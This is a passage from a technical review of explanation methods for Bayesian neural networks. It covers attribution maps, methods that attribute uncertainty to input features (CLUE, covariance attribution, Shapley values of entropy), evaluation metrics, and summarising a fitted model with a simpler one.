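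The union map is easier to misread. In the example, its total relevance is 10, although no single network's map adds up to more than 1. Each pixel's percentile comes from a separate ranking of the sampled networks, so the union map need not resemble any one network's explanation. It also doesn't show which pixels the networks use together.

Clustering keeps that information. It would sort the example's maps into ten groups of ten, one group for each pixel. Bykov and colleagues clustered the maps that a small network with dropout produced for a picture of trousers. They shrank the maps, linked each one to its nearest neighbours and found seven clusters. They treat the size of each cluster as the strength of a "strategy". In the 2021 version of their paper, they claimed to uncover multiple prediction strategies in BNNs, but in the 2025 journal version they warn that the clusters may not match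 separate peaks of the posterior. The warning is needed because the draws came from dropout, so they were all variants of one trained network.

### When the mean map explains the mean output

The mean map has a mathematical justification that the other summaries lack. Let $\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s f(x; w_s)$ be the average output of $S$ sampled networks, and let $T$ be an attribution method that is linear, so that $T[af + bg] = a\,T[f] + b\,T[g]$ for any functions $f$ and $g$ and numbers $a$ and $b$. Then

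$$T[\bar f\,] = T\!\left[\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} f(\cdot\,; w_s)\right] = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} T[f(\cdot\,; w_s)] .$$

The explanation of the mean output is therefore the mean of the explanations. The gradient is linear because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Integrated gradients and LRP-0 are linear too, since they only integrate gradients or multiply them by numbers that don't depend on the weights. ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient doesn't exist, but Bykov and colleagues prove that the result still holds at almost every input. Because of the lemma, software can explain the average of 100 networks without holding them all in memory at once.

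The lemma does not cover every mean map. Averaging absolute gradients breaks the identity. For example, slopes of 2 and −1 have a mean of 0.5 but a mean absolute value of 1.5. The proof also does not cover LRP-ε, because its small constant acts on each network's internal values, which can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Bykov and colleagues still use LRP-ε in their main numerical test.

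A more serious gap concerns what the networks output. Classifiers usually compute a raw score $z$ and then convert it into a probability, such as $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ for two classes. Attribution methods usually explain the raw score, but a BNN averages the probabilities. Applied to raw scores, the lemma explains the average score, which the BNN never reports. The gradient of the probability it does report is

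$$\frac{\partial \bar p}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_s(1 - p_s)\,\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial x_j} .$$

The factor $p_s(1 - p_s)$ gives little weight to networks that are nearly certain, which can reverse the sign of an explanation. Suppose one sampled network gives a patient a score of 6, which rises by 2 per decade of age, and another gives a score of 0, which falls by 1 per decade. The mean slope of the scores is +0.5, so age seems to raise the risk. But the first network's probability is 0.998 and hardly changes with age, while the second's is 0.5 and falls quickly. The BNN's predicted risk is the average of the two probabilities, about 75%, and the slope of that average is about −0.12 per decade.

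Applying the attribution to each network's probability solves the problem, since the lemma then applies to the quantity that the BNN reports. Integrated gradients seems a better choice here than the plain gradient, which is close to zero for a nearly certain network and so doesn't show what made the network certain.

### Digits, tumours and watermarks

Bykov and colleagues first tested their maps on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs. Since the background carries no information about the digit, a good explanation should highlight the digit. They computed 100 maps for each of 10,000 test images and used two measures. The first, the localisation score, is the chance that a random digit pixel has a higher relevance than a random background pixel. The second is the share of all positive relevance that falls on the digit.

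| Map | Localisation, ensemble | Share on digit, ensemble | Localisation, dropout | Share on digit, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One network with the mean weights | – | – | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Mean of the maps | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 5th percentile | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| 95th percentile | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

(The ensemble has no entry for mean weights because averaging the weights of 100 separately trained networks doesn't give a sensible network.)

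Bykov and colleagues conclude that the union map covers more of the digit, and that the intersection map marks fewer pixels, nearly all of them on the digit. The figures support this, but they also suggest a less interesting reason for the union map's high localisation score. In the mean map for the ensemble, 94% of the positive relevance is on the digit, yet localisation is no better than chance. This would happen if the digit contained both the highest and the lowest scores, with the background near zero in between. A digit pixel whose relevance varies widely between draws would then have a very high 95th percentile and a very low 5th percentile, which fits the nearly mirror-image scores of 0.88 and 0.16. If so, the absolute values of a single map might locate the digit about as well, but the comparison doesn't include that control.

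The intersection map can also be empty. With a Laplace approximation, the map's average share on the digit was 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.41, which is almost the largest possible for that average. The share must have been close to 0 or 1 for nearly every image. In about a fifth of the images, probably no pixel kept a positive score.

The second test used 22,302 image patches from 200 lung-cancer cases and a dropout network that classified 87% of the test patches correctly. Pathologists had marked individual cancer cells on some of the slides. The localisation score was 0.653 for the network with mean weights, 0.664 for the mean map, 0.682 for the median and 0.720 for the 99th percentile. The scores rise steadily, but each has a standard deviation of about 0.17 across images, so the improvement is a poor guide to how well the map will do on any one slide. Bykov and colleagues expect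 the maps to make diagnosis faster, but did not test them with pathologists.

These localisation scores also assume that the network uses the right part of the image. The random backgrounds make this a fair assumption for the digits, but a cancer classifier might rely on a staining artefact, and a map that showed this faithfully would score badly.

The third experiment looked for such misplaced reliance. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on the Pascal VOC 2007 photographs recognise horses partly by a photographer's watermark. The watermark remained visible in the 5th-percentile map, so at least 95% of the sampled networks gave it positive relevance. Chinese-language watermarks also remained visible for the ImageNet classes "carton" and "monitor". The intersection map is useful here because a single heat map might highlight a watermark by accident. However, the evidence is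 a handful of example images. If the networks were sampled using dropout, as in the paper's other experiments with this network design, the 95% describes agreement among variants of one trained network.

### Whether averaging makes explanations steadier

An attacker can make small changes to an image that move the pixels highlighted in a heat map but leave the predicted class the same. Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether averaging LRP maps over a posterior prevents this. They attacked 500 test images from each dataset and measured what share of the most relevant pixels stayed the same.

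On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the BNNs' maps were considerably more stable than those of ordinary networks and of networks trained to resist attacks. This held with both variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The improvement was modest on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Ordinary networks had unstable maps even for images where the attack barely changed the predicted probabilities, whereas for the BNNs the stability of the map and of the prediction rose together.

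Carbone and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that training data determine a network's slope only in the directions in which the data vary. Suppose every training example has $x_2 = 0$ and the true function is $x_1$. Then $f(x) = x_1 + c\,x_2$ fits perfectly for any $c$. A single network might end up with $c = 5$, so its gradient is $(1, 5)$ and its explanation gives most weight to a feature that never varied. If positive and negative values of $c$ are equally probable under the posterior, the mean gradient is $(1, 0)$, which is steadier and simpler. They prove a general version of this cancellation for infinitely wide networks with unlimited data and an uninformative prior. They suggest that CIFAR-10 is too complex for its size to approach those conditions.

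The cancellation applies only to the mean. If $c$ has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, its 95th percentile is 8.2, so a union map of gradients would highlight $x_2$ far more strongly than $x_1$. The mean of 100 draws would still have a standard error of 0.5, which is one reason more draws give steadier maps. Averaging a hundred separately trained networks might give much of the same benefit, but Carbone and colleagues compare their BNNs with single networks.

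### Doubt about the weights and errors in the explanation

The range of maps reflects doubt about the weights, not whether the attribution method describes the networks correctly. Suppose every sampled network computes $\min(x, 1)$. At $x = 2$, the gradient is 0 in every draw, which gives the feature no credit. Integrated gradients from a reference of 0 gives 1 in every draw, which credits the feature with the whole output. Both ranges have zero width even though the methods disagree. A user who saw only one range could easily mistake agreement among the networks for proof that the explanation is right.

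Different attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that there are no standard tests of faithfulness for a distribution of explanations. The range of explanations also depends on the approximate posterior, so if the approximation is overconfident about the function, the explanations will probably look too certain as well.

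Slack and colleagues (2020) put intervals around explanations for another reason, which is that some attribution methods are random. LIME, for example, makes thousands of altered copies of an input, runs the model on each and fits a small linear model to the results, whose coefficients are the explanation. A second run uses different copies and gives somewhat different coefficients. An interval for this sampling error makes sense even when the model has fixed weights. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, describe the explanations of Slack and colleagues as distributions from which a user can construct confidence intervals.

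The two kinds of interval need different methods to narrow them. Suppose LIME's coefficient for age has a sampling error of 0.1 with 5,000 altered copies, and the true coefficient varies between posterior draws with a standard deviation of 0.3. Using 20,000 copies would halve the sampling error to 0.05 but leave the standard deviation between draws at 0.3. Only more training data or a stronger prior could reduce that standard deviation.

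### Withholding explanations when the model is uncertain

If the sampled networks disagree strongly about a prediction, any single explanation of it is doubtful. Zhu and colleagues propose withholding explanations when epistemic uncertainty is high, and otherwise choosing the type of explanation based on aleatoric uncertainty. If aleatoric uncertainty is low, the user sees SHAP feature scores, which average a feature's effect over different subsets of the other features. If it is high, the user sees the most similar training example with a different label.

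Their evidence for withholding is mainly the most uncertain case in each of two datasets, where the explanation clearly made no sense. In ten other comparisons on tabular data, they measured how closely aleatoric uncertainty tracked the instability of SHAP scores, before and after removing the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty. Removing these cases usually strengthened the relationship when uncertainty was calculated with a nearest-neighbour method, but weakened it on five of the ten datasets when it was calculated with the entropy formula that BNNs commonly use.

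Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ran a broader test in which they added noise to inputs and compared the ranking of features before and after. On three datasets, SHAP explanations of random forests were much less stable for the third of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty than for the others. Withholding the most uncertain half of the explanations raised the average rank correlation from 0.821 to 0.937 on a dataset of dried beans, but only from 0.740 to 0.777 on a dataset of wines.

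The rule also discards many stable explanations in the wine data. Mikriukov and colleagues counted an explanation as stable if its rank correlation was at least 0.7. Their figures imply that about 64% of all the wine explanations were stable, compared with 73.5% of those left after the rule withheld half, so the rule removed 43% of the stable ones.

The gains were smaller for LIME explanations of neural networks with Monte Carlo dropout, which are closer to a BNN. Withholding half the explanations raised the average correlation from 0.635 to 0.692 for beans but lowered it from 0.747 to 0.725 for wines.

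Mikriukov and colleagues also argue that explanations are more faithful when uncertainty is low. When they replaced SHAP's highest-ranked features with typical values, predictions changed more in low-uncertainty cases than in high-uncertainty ones. But a confident prediction has more room to change, so replacing randomly chosen features might have produced a similar difference. They report that a second test, of whether explanations pick out real features over noise, also supported their claim.

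An explanation's instability is also an imperfect reason to withhold it. If a model's behaviour changes quickly between similar patients, a faithful explanation has to change quickly too. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest a milder alternative, spending more computation on explaining the uncertain cases. A BNN's user could also look at the range of maps to see whether the networks rely on some of the same evidence or on entirely different evidence.

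Zhu and colleagues consider high epistemic uncertainty an explanation in its own right, because it shows the user that the model lacks training for this case. That is useful, but it doesn't identify the inputs responsible.

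## Finding which inputs make the model uncertain

When a model is very unsure about a patient, the cause may be a mistyped age, a rare combination of test results or a blurred scan. One way to find the cause is to change the input until the model becomes more certain and see what had to change. Another is *uncertainty attribution*, which scores each input feature by its contribution to the uncertainty. An ordinary attribution map can't replace either method, because a feature can strongly affect a prediction without affecting its uncertainty. For example, if every sampled network adds the same amount of risk for smoking, smoking raises the predicted risk but not the disagreement between networks.

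### Changing an input until the model is certain

Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, look for a small, plausible change to an input that makes a BNN more certain. Adjusting an image's pixels directly can reduce the uncertainty, but it tends to produce noise rather than a plausible image. They therefore first train a variational autoencoder on the inputs. This generative model has an encoder, which compresses an input into a short code $z$, and a decoder $g$, which turns a code back into an input. Because the decoder has learned from real inputs, its outputs usually resemble them.

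Their method, CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), searches over codes. For an uncertain input $x_0$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{H}(y \mid g(z)) + \lambda\,\lVert g(z) - x_0 \rVert_1 ,$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the BNN's uncertainty about the decoded input and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from the original. (A further term can penalise changes in the prediction, but the main experiments leave it out.) The search starts from the code of $x_0$ and takes at most 35 gradient steps. The user then sees the difference between the decoded result and $x_0$. For tabular data, the display highlights every numerical feature that moved by at least 15 percentile points and every categorical feature that changed.

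A change to an input that makes the BNN more certain might only exploit a quirk of the BNN. Detecting this requires knowing the true uncertainty, so Antorán and colleagues trained another generative model on real data and treated it as the true source of inputs and outcomes. They trained the BNN and CLUE's autoencoder on artificial data drawn from this source model, then generated explanations for uncertain cases. To measure how much aleatoric uncertainty each change removed, they compared the outcome's true entropy under the source model before and after the change. For epistemic uncertainty, they measured the fall in the BNN's prediction error.

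Antorán and colleagues compared CLUE with a single step along the gradient of the uncertainty and with U-FIDO, which replaces some features with values predicted from the others. They made ten comparisons, covering five datasets and two kinds of uncertainty, and scored each method on both the uncertainty removed and the size of the change to the input. CLUE and U-FIDO each had the best score in four comparisons, the gradient step in one, and all three tied in the last. CLUE's lead was clearest on handwritten digits, the data with the most features. When the score used plausibility instead of the size of the change, CLUE did best in eight of the ten comparisons according to the paper's text, but the paper's table shows six wins and a three-way tie. The artificial data also came from a type of autoencoder, so they may have been unusually easy for CLUE's own autoencoder to imitate, although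 Antorán and colleagues report similar results on real data.

The user study is more favourable to CLUE. Participants saw a case where the BNN was uncertain and a similar one where it was certain, then predicted whether the BNN would be certain on a third. The questions used data on law students' grades and on criminal reoffending. Each version of the survey had ten participants, all graduate students in machine learning, who answered 18 questions.

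| How the certain case was chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% |
| A person picked a similar real case | 62.2% |
| Random real case | 61.7% |
| One step along the gradient | 52.8% |

These percentages correspond to 148, 112, 111 and 95 correct answers out of 180. The gradient step did little better than chance, and Antorán and colleagues conclude that it misled people. CLUE's lead is large, but the significance tests assume that the answers were independent, which the researchers acknowledge may not be true. The participants also had far more training in machine learning than most doctors or loan officers. They learned to predict when the BNN would be uncertain, which they could do without knowing how it computes its uncertainty.

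### Several changes may work equally well

Suppose a patient has a high tumour marker, which suggests cancer, and a clear scan, which suggests the opposite. The model is uncertain because the two conflict. Lowering the marker or making the scan abnormal would resolve the conflict. CLUE returns whichever change gives the lower value of $\mathcal{L}$, which depends partly on the units of the two features. A doctor who sees only the marker highlighted could easily conclude that the scan had nothing to do with the uncertainty.

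Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, therefore return several explanations. Their first method, δ-CLUE, starts the search from many random codes and keeps each search within a distance $\delta$ of the original code. Many of the searches find nearly the same answer. Their second, ∇-CLUE, searches for $k$ codes together and rewards them for being different:

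$$\mathcal{L}(z_1, \dots, z_k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}(z_i) - \lambda_D\, D(z_1, \dots, z_k) .$$

The diversity $D$ might be the average distance between the codes. For one ambiguous digit, the results include a clear 7 and a clear 9. Having several explanations is also more useful when a person has to act on them, because some may suggest changes the person can't make, such as changing their age. But a set of possible changes doesn't show how much each feature contributed to the original uncertainty.

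Both methods need a new search for every input. GLAM-CLUE avoids this by learning one fixed shift in the autoencoder's code, for instance from uncertain 7s to certain 7s. Training keeps the shift small and the decoded inputs close to real inputs on which the BNN is certain. It uses the BNN only to sort the inputs into certain and uncertain groups. The shift therefore describes how the two groups typically differ, and the BNN may still be uncertain about a particular 7 after the shift.

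### Dividing the variance among the features

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, divide the uncertainty among the features without changing the input. Like Bykov and colleagues, they compute one attribution for each sampled network, but they then calculate how these attributions vary together. Let $a_i$ be the attribution of feature $i$, which differs between networks, and suppose that each network's attributions add up to its prediction $y$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, so

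$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i a_i\Big) = \sum_i \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}(a_i, a_j) .$$

The covariance matrix of the attributions therefore accounts for the whole variance of the prediction. Its diagonal entries give the contribution of each feature alone, and the other entries give the joint contributions of pairs of features. The method explains only disagreement between networks, so it leaves out noise in the outcome.

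Suppose two draws of the weights give a patient's two features the attributions (3, −1) and (1, 1). The first feature has a mean of 2 and the second a mean of 0, and each is 1 away from its mean in both draws. Whenever one is above its mean, the other is below, so the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its entries add up to 0, which is correct because both networks predict 2. A map that shows only the diagonal would mark two features as uncertain even though the prediction doesn't vary.

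The full matrix is too large to show for most inputs. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, it has 307,720 distinct entries. Bley and colleagues offer two summaries. One is the diagonal, and the other is the row sums, which split each joint contribution equally between its two features. In the example, both row sums are 0, which describes this patient's uncertainty correctly but doesn't show that the networks disagree about both features. If the networks are linear and both features equal 1, setting the second feature to 0 changes the predictions to 3 and 1, and their variance rises from 0 to 1. The diagonal would have shown the disagreement that causes this rise. So row sums are better for explaining the present uncertainty, and the diagonal is better for finding disagreements that cancel.

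For linear models, the matrix is the covariance of the weights with each entry multiplied by the values of the two corresponding features. This gives the same breakdown as the earlier Bayesian regression. At $x = 10$, with the intercept treated as a feature that always equals 1, the breakdown is 0.04 for the intercept and 1 for the slope.

The method requires attributions that add up to the whole prediction. Integrated gradients add up to the difference between that prediction and the prediction at a reference input, so their covariance matrix explains only the variance of that difference. In the same regression, a reference of $x = 0$ gives a total of 1, which leaves out the intercept's 0.04. A reference of $x = 9$ gives a total of 0.01, because the networks differ little on how much the prediction changes from 9 to 10. To explain a prediction's full variance with integrated gradients, the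 user needs a reference at which the networks agree.

Bley and colleagues report that their explanations are substantially more faithful than those from ordinary attribution methods applied directly to the variance. In a practical example, they used the explanations to find gaps in the training data and got a more accurate model after filling them.

### Following the gradient of the uncertainty

It might seem simpler to treat the uncertainty as the output and compute its slope with respect to each feature. But for two classes, the slope of the total entropy is

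$$\frac{\partial H(\bar p)}{\partial x_j} = \log_2\!\left(\frac{1 - \bar p}{\bar p}\right) \frac{\partial \bar p}{\partial x_j} ,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability of the first class. At $\bar p = 0.5$ the logarithm is 0, so every feature gets a score of zero exactly where the model is most uncertain.

*Gradient-based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) introduces UA-Backprop, which passes the uncertainty back to the pixels in three steps to avoid vanishing gradients. It first divides the uncertainty among the classes, since entropy is a sum with one term per class. For each sampled network, it then divides each class's share among the raw scores that produced the class probabilities. Finally, it distributes each raw score's share over the pixels in proportion to a rescaled map of how strongly each pixel affects that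 score, and averages the results over the networks. This takes one backward pass, whereas CLUE runs a separate search for each input.

The pixel scores are positive and add up exactly to the uncertainty, a property called completeness. Their adding up is weak evidence that the method divides the uncertainty correctly among the pixels, because it rescales the shares at every step to make them add up.

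The last step also uses only the size of each pixel's effect, not its sign. Suppose two pixels are equally bright. The first has a gradient of +5 in every network, while the second has +5 in half of them and −5 in the other half. UA-Backprop gives both the same score, although the networks disagree only about the second. Covariance attribution with gradient times input would give the first a variance of zero. A UA-Backprop map may therefore largely repeat the explanation of the prediction.

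This kind of repetition is hard to interpret in practice. *Attribution and Uncertainty Behavior of Learned Residual Gyro Correction for Gyro-Stellar Estimation* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a network that corrects gyroscope readings and also outputs a variance for each correction. The same inputs accounted for both the correction and the variance. When the readings were more disturbed, the variance rose but the important time steps stayed the same. The paper's explanation, that the noise made the same readings more ambiguous, is plausible, but an engineer couldn't use these scores to find out when the disturbance occurred.

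### Shapley values of entropy

Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, average a feature's effect over every possible order of adding the features. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, apply this idea to entropy in place of the prediction. In the version that Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, describe, the value of a set $S$ of known features is

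$$v(S) = E\big[H(Y \mid x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] ,$$

where $x_S$ holds the patient's own values for the features in $S$ and the average runs over other values of the remaining features $X_{\bar S}$.

Suppose the average entropy is 0.4 bits with neither feature fixed, 0.5 with only the patient's age fixed, 0.6 with only the patient's blood pressure fixed, and 0.9 with both fixed. Age adds 0.1 if it is fixed first and 0.3 if it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.2. Blood pressure adds 0.2 if first and 0.4 if second, so its value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.5 bits, the difference between this patient's entropy and the average.

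The scores only explain how the model's uncertainty about a patient differs from its average uncertainty. If a model is equally unsure about every patient, all the scores are zero, even if the model is useless. The scores also depend on the values used for the missing features. Combining a newborn's age with an adult's smoking history creates a patient unlike any in the training data, and a BNN's uncertainty about such a patient would affect the scores of real patients. Computation is also a problem. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software usually has to sample them.

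Koenen and colleagues extend the method to models with several dependent outputs, such as a forecast for each part of a day. They compute Shapley values for the entropy of each output separately, for the entropy of each output given the earlier ones, and for the joint entropy of all outputs. A feature's Shapley values for the conditional entropies add up to its value for the joint entropy, by the chain rule of entropy. Subtracting its joint value from the sum of its values for the separate entropies gives its effect on the dependence between outputs.

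Scoring each output separately misses this dependence. For example, if two normally distributed outputs each have variance 1 and a feature raises their correlation from 0 to 0.92, the entropy of each output stays the same, so the feature scores zero in both separate explanations. But the joint entropy falls by 0.94 nats. Koenen and colleagues constructed a similar case with four outputs, and their joint method found the feature that controlled only the correlation.

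A lower joint entropy can leave a user more uncertain about the quantity they need. In the two-output example, the joint entropy falls but the variance of the total rises from 2 to 3.84. If the outputs are morning and afternoon bicycle rentals, someone planning staff for the whole day faces more uncertainty. In real rental data, Koenen and colleagues found a feature of this kind, the early-morning temperature, which on one weekend day lowered the joint entropy and made the rental blocks more dependent on each other. Their scores don't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty unless the model already does.

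### Explanations that depend on a second network

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, define uncertainty in a way that makes it easy to divide. Their method, egRUE, needs no posterior. It takes the compressed version of a patient's data inside an ordinary network and trains a decoder to reconstruct the original data from it. If $\hat x_j$ is the reconstruction of feature $j$ and $\omega_j$ is that feature's share of the total absolute attribution for the prediction, the uncertainty is

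$$\sigma(x) = \sum_j \omega_j\,|x_j - \hat x_j| .$$

Each term is one feature's contribution. A feature scores highly if it matters to the prediction and the decoder reconstructs it badly.

In one case, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old smoker, with an uncertainty of 0.916, of which smoking contributed 0.48. An oncologist commented that a yes-or-no entry for smoking was insufficient and that the model needed data on how much the man smoked. This medical explanation is useful, but it came from the oncologist, as the calculation shows only that the decoder reconstructed an important entry badly.

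The total score worked well as a warning of unfamiliar inputs and prediction errors. When tested on retinal scans from another source but with familiar diagnoses, egRUE ranked a random outside scan as more uncertain than a random familiar one 96% of the time, compared with 74% for a BNN. Its score also had the highest correlation with prediction error on three of four medical datasets. On the fourth, a colorectal cancer dataset, plain entropy had a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for egRUE.

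There is less evidence for the explanations. Five medical experts judged nine predictions about blood cells, six of them wrong. Even when they saw the uncertainty score, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The explanations generally lowered their confidence in wrong predictions with high uncertainty and raised it in correct ones. But for wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the explanation raised an expert's confidence in 4 of 15 responses. The experts said the explanation matched their own doubts about the image. An explanation of uncertainty that seems sensible can therefore make a wrong prediction more convincing.

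Wang, Duell and colleagues write that they avoid the generative model that CLUE needs, but their decoder is still a second neural network, no easier to understand than the first. If poor training makes the decoder reconstruct smoking badly, the user will see a high uncertainty score for smoking. Their proof that egRUE bounds the prediction error assumes a well-trained model with invertible layers, which a user can't take for granted.

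Antorán and colleagues measured the equivalent problem for CLUE. When they passed uncertain digits through a small autoencoder without searching, the BNN became much more certain, because the autoencoder had removed the digits' unusual details. CLUE then highlighted details that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce, whether or not they had made the BNN uncertain. With larger autoencoders, CLUE needed smaller changes to reach the same certainty. Showing the plain reconstruction next to the final image would help users notice this problem. All three of CLUE's successors have it too.

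Covariance attribution and UA-Backprop don't need a second network because they use only the sampled networks that produced the uncertainty. Entropy-based Shapley values don't need one either if the missing values come from other patients in the dataset. Drawing values that fit the patient's known features avoids creating impossible combinations of features, but generally requires another model.

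### How well the scores hold up

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, tested the diagonal version of covariance attribution with several ordinary attribution methods. They used eight measures of five properties:

- *Correctness*: replacing the highest-scored features should reduce the uncertainty.
- *Consistency*: repeated runs on the same input should give similar scores (two measures).
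- *Continuity*: similar inputs with similar uncertainty should get similar scores.
- *Compactness*: a few features should account for most of the total.
- *Conveyance*: uncertainty added to a feature should appear in its score. One measure pushes a feature to an extreme value and checks whether its rank rises. Two others compare the scores with a linear approximation of how random changes in the network affect the attributions.

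Schiller and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers of 50 units to predict wine-quality ratings from 11 features, and a small convolutional network to classify handwritten digits. Both networks used either Monte Carlo dropout or dropconnect, which switches off random weights instead of whole units. They examined 100 test cases in each of five splits of the data.

| Measure | LRP | Integrated gradients | Input × gradient | Sampled SHAP | LIME |
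|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (lower is better) | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Consistency of ranks (higher) | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Continuity (lower) | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Compactness (lower) | 1.722 | 1.704 | 1.695 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
| Conveyance, rise in rank (higher) | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Conveyance, linear approximation, ranks (higher) | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

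LRP and the two gradient methods beat SHAP and LIME on nearly every measure. Schiller and colleagues expected this because SHAP and LIME used random sampling here, so the covariance included their sampling error as well as disagreement between networks. Yet SHAP had by far the best continuity. The compactness scores suggest this is because SHAP scored all 11 features almost equally. Its compactness was 2.378, and the maximum, reached when every feature has the same score, is 2.398. Such scores hardly change from one input to the next, so they look stable but carry almost no information. This would also explain why repeated SHAP runs agreed closely on one consistency measure, cosine similarity (0.964), but not on the other, the ranking of features.

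The measures also disagreed in other ways. Pushing a feature to an extreme value raised its rank with the LRP and gradient methods on the wine data, but inverting patches of pixels in the digits lowered their rank with every method. The rise in rank and the agreement with the linear approximation were almost uncorrelated, although both are meant to measure conveyance. Schiller and colleagues regard the two measures as complementary, which may be right. But input × gradient multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, so an extreme value would tend to raise the score's variance whether or not the model detected it as unusual.

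Dropconnect scored better than dropout on correctness for both datasets. It also usually agreed more closely with the linear approximation, but the comparison is uneven. Schiller and colleagues applied dropconnect only to the last layer to save computation, but they applied dropout to all the fully connected layers, whose combined effect is harder to approximate.

Of these properties, only correctness is measured by comparing the scores with changes in the model's reported uncertainty. This measure separated the methods only slightly on the wine data, and on the digits its ranking varied greatly between images. One reason, which Schiller and colleagues acknowledge, is that replacing a feature can create an unfamiliar input and so add uncertainty. Cancellation between features may be another. For the patient with attributions (3, −1) and (1, 1), removing either feature from the linear networks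 raises the variance from 0 to 1. The other measures don't use the covariances between features, so they can't detect that a diagonal map leaves them out. Such a map could do well on all of those measures and still attribute uncertainty to two features when the prediction has none.

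## Describing a fitted model through a simpler model or through its training data

A feature score explains one prediction, so a doctor who wants to know how a model treats age in general would have to compare scores across many patients. Fitting a simpler model to the predictions shows the general pattern more directly. Tracing a prediction back to the training data shows which past patients it depends on. Neither approach requires interpreting the model's weights.

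### Projecting each sampled function onto a simpler one

Woody, Carvalho and Murray (2019), in *Model interpretation through lower-dimensional posterior summarization*, first fit a flexible Bayesian model and then look for a simple function that matches its predictions at a chosen set of inputs. They repeat the match for every function sampled from the posterior. Let $\tilde X$ be the table of chosen inputs, with a column of ones for the intercept, and let $f^{(k)}$ list the outputs of the $k$-th sampled function at those inputs. The coefficients of the best linear summary are

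$$\beta^{(k)} = (\tilde X^{\top}\tilde X)^{-1}\tilde X^{\top} f^{(k)} .$$

This is ordinary least squares with the model's outputs in place of the observed outcomes. A thousand sampled functions give a thousand values for the coefficient on age, and their spread shows how uncertain that coefficient is. The method needs only sampled outputs, so it also works for a BNN, and weight symmetries don't affect it.

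Any function has a best linear summary, however badly a line describes it. Woody and colleagues therefore measure the share of the variation in the function's outputs that the summary $\gamma$ reproduces:

$$R^2_\gamma = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(f(\tilde x_i) - \gamma(\tilde x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(f(\tilde x_i) - \bar f\big)^2} ,$$

where $\bar f$ is the average output. Suppose every sampled function is $f(x) = x^2$ and the chosen inputs are −1, 0 and 1. The outputs are 1, 0 and 1, and the best line is flat at a height of 2/3. Its squared errors add up to 1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 2/3, which is also the total variation around the average, so $R^2_\gamma$ is 0. Every draw gives a slope of exactly 0. A user who saw only the slope and its uncertainty would conclude that $x$ certainly has no effect, although $x$ alone determines the output. The measure of fit has to appear next to the slope.

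The linear summary also depends on the choice of inputs. At 0, 1 and 2, the summary of the same function has a slope of 2 and explains 92% of the variation.

Woody and colleagues applied the method to house prices in California's census tracts. A Gaussian process predicted the logarithm of the median house value from income, population, number of rooms, longitude and latitude, and explained 83% of the variation in the outcome. A linear summary explained only 66% of the variation in the model's predictions, and using it in place of the full model would have widened the prediction intervals by roughly 57%. An additive summary, with a separate curve for each feature, explained 76%. They then fitted a small decision tree to what the additive summary missed, and the tree split mainly on longitude and latitude. Modeling those two features jointly in the summary raised the share to 81%, though the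 intervals would still have been about 35% wider than the full model's.

The intervals around the linear coefficients were about 30% narrower than those from an ordinary regression on the same data, even though the linear summary missed a third of the variation. These intervals describe uncertainty about which line best fits the model, so a narrow interval is not evidence that a line is good enough. They also depend on the Gaussian process itself. If it fits the prices badly, its errors will carry over to every summary.

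This method uses the outcomes only once, to compute the posterior. The analyst can then try as many summaries as they like without choosing one because it happened to fit the noise, which is a risk when trying several simple models on the original data. *Lower-dimensional posterior density and cluster summaries for overparameterized Bayesian models* (2025) extends the method from regression to densities and clusters.

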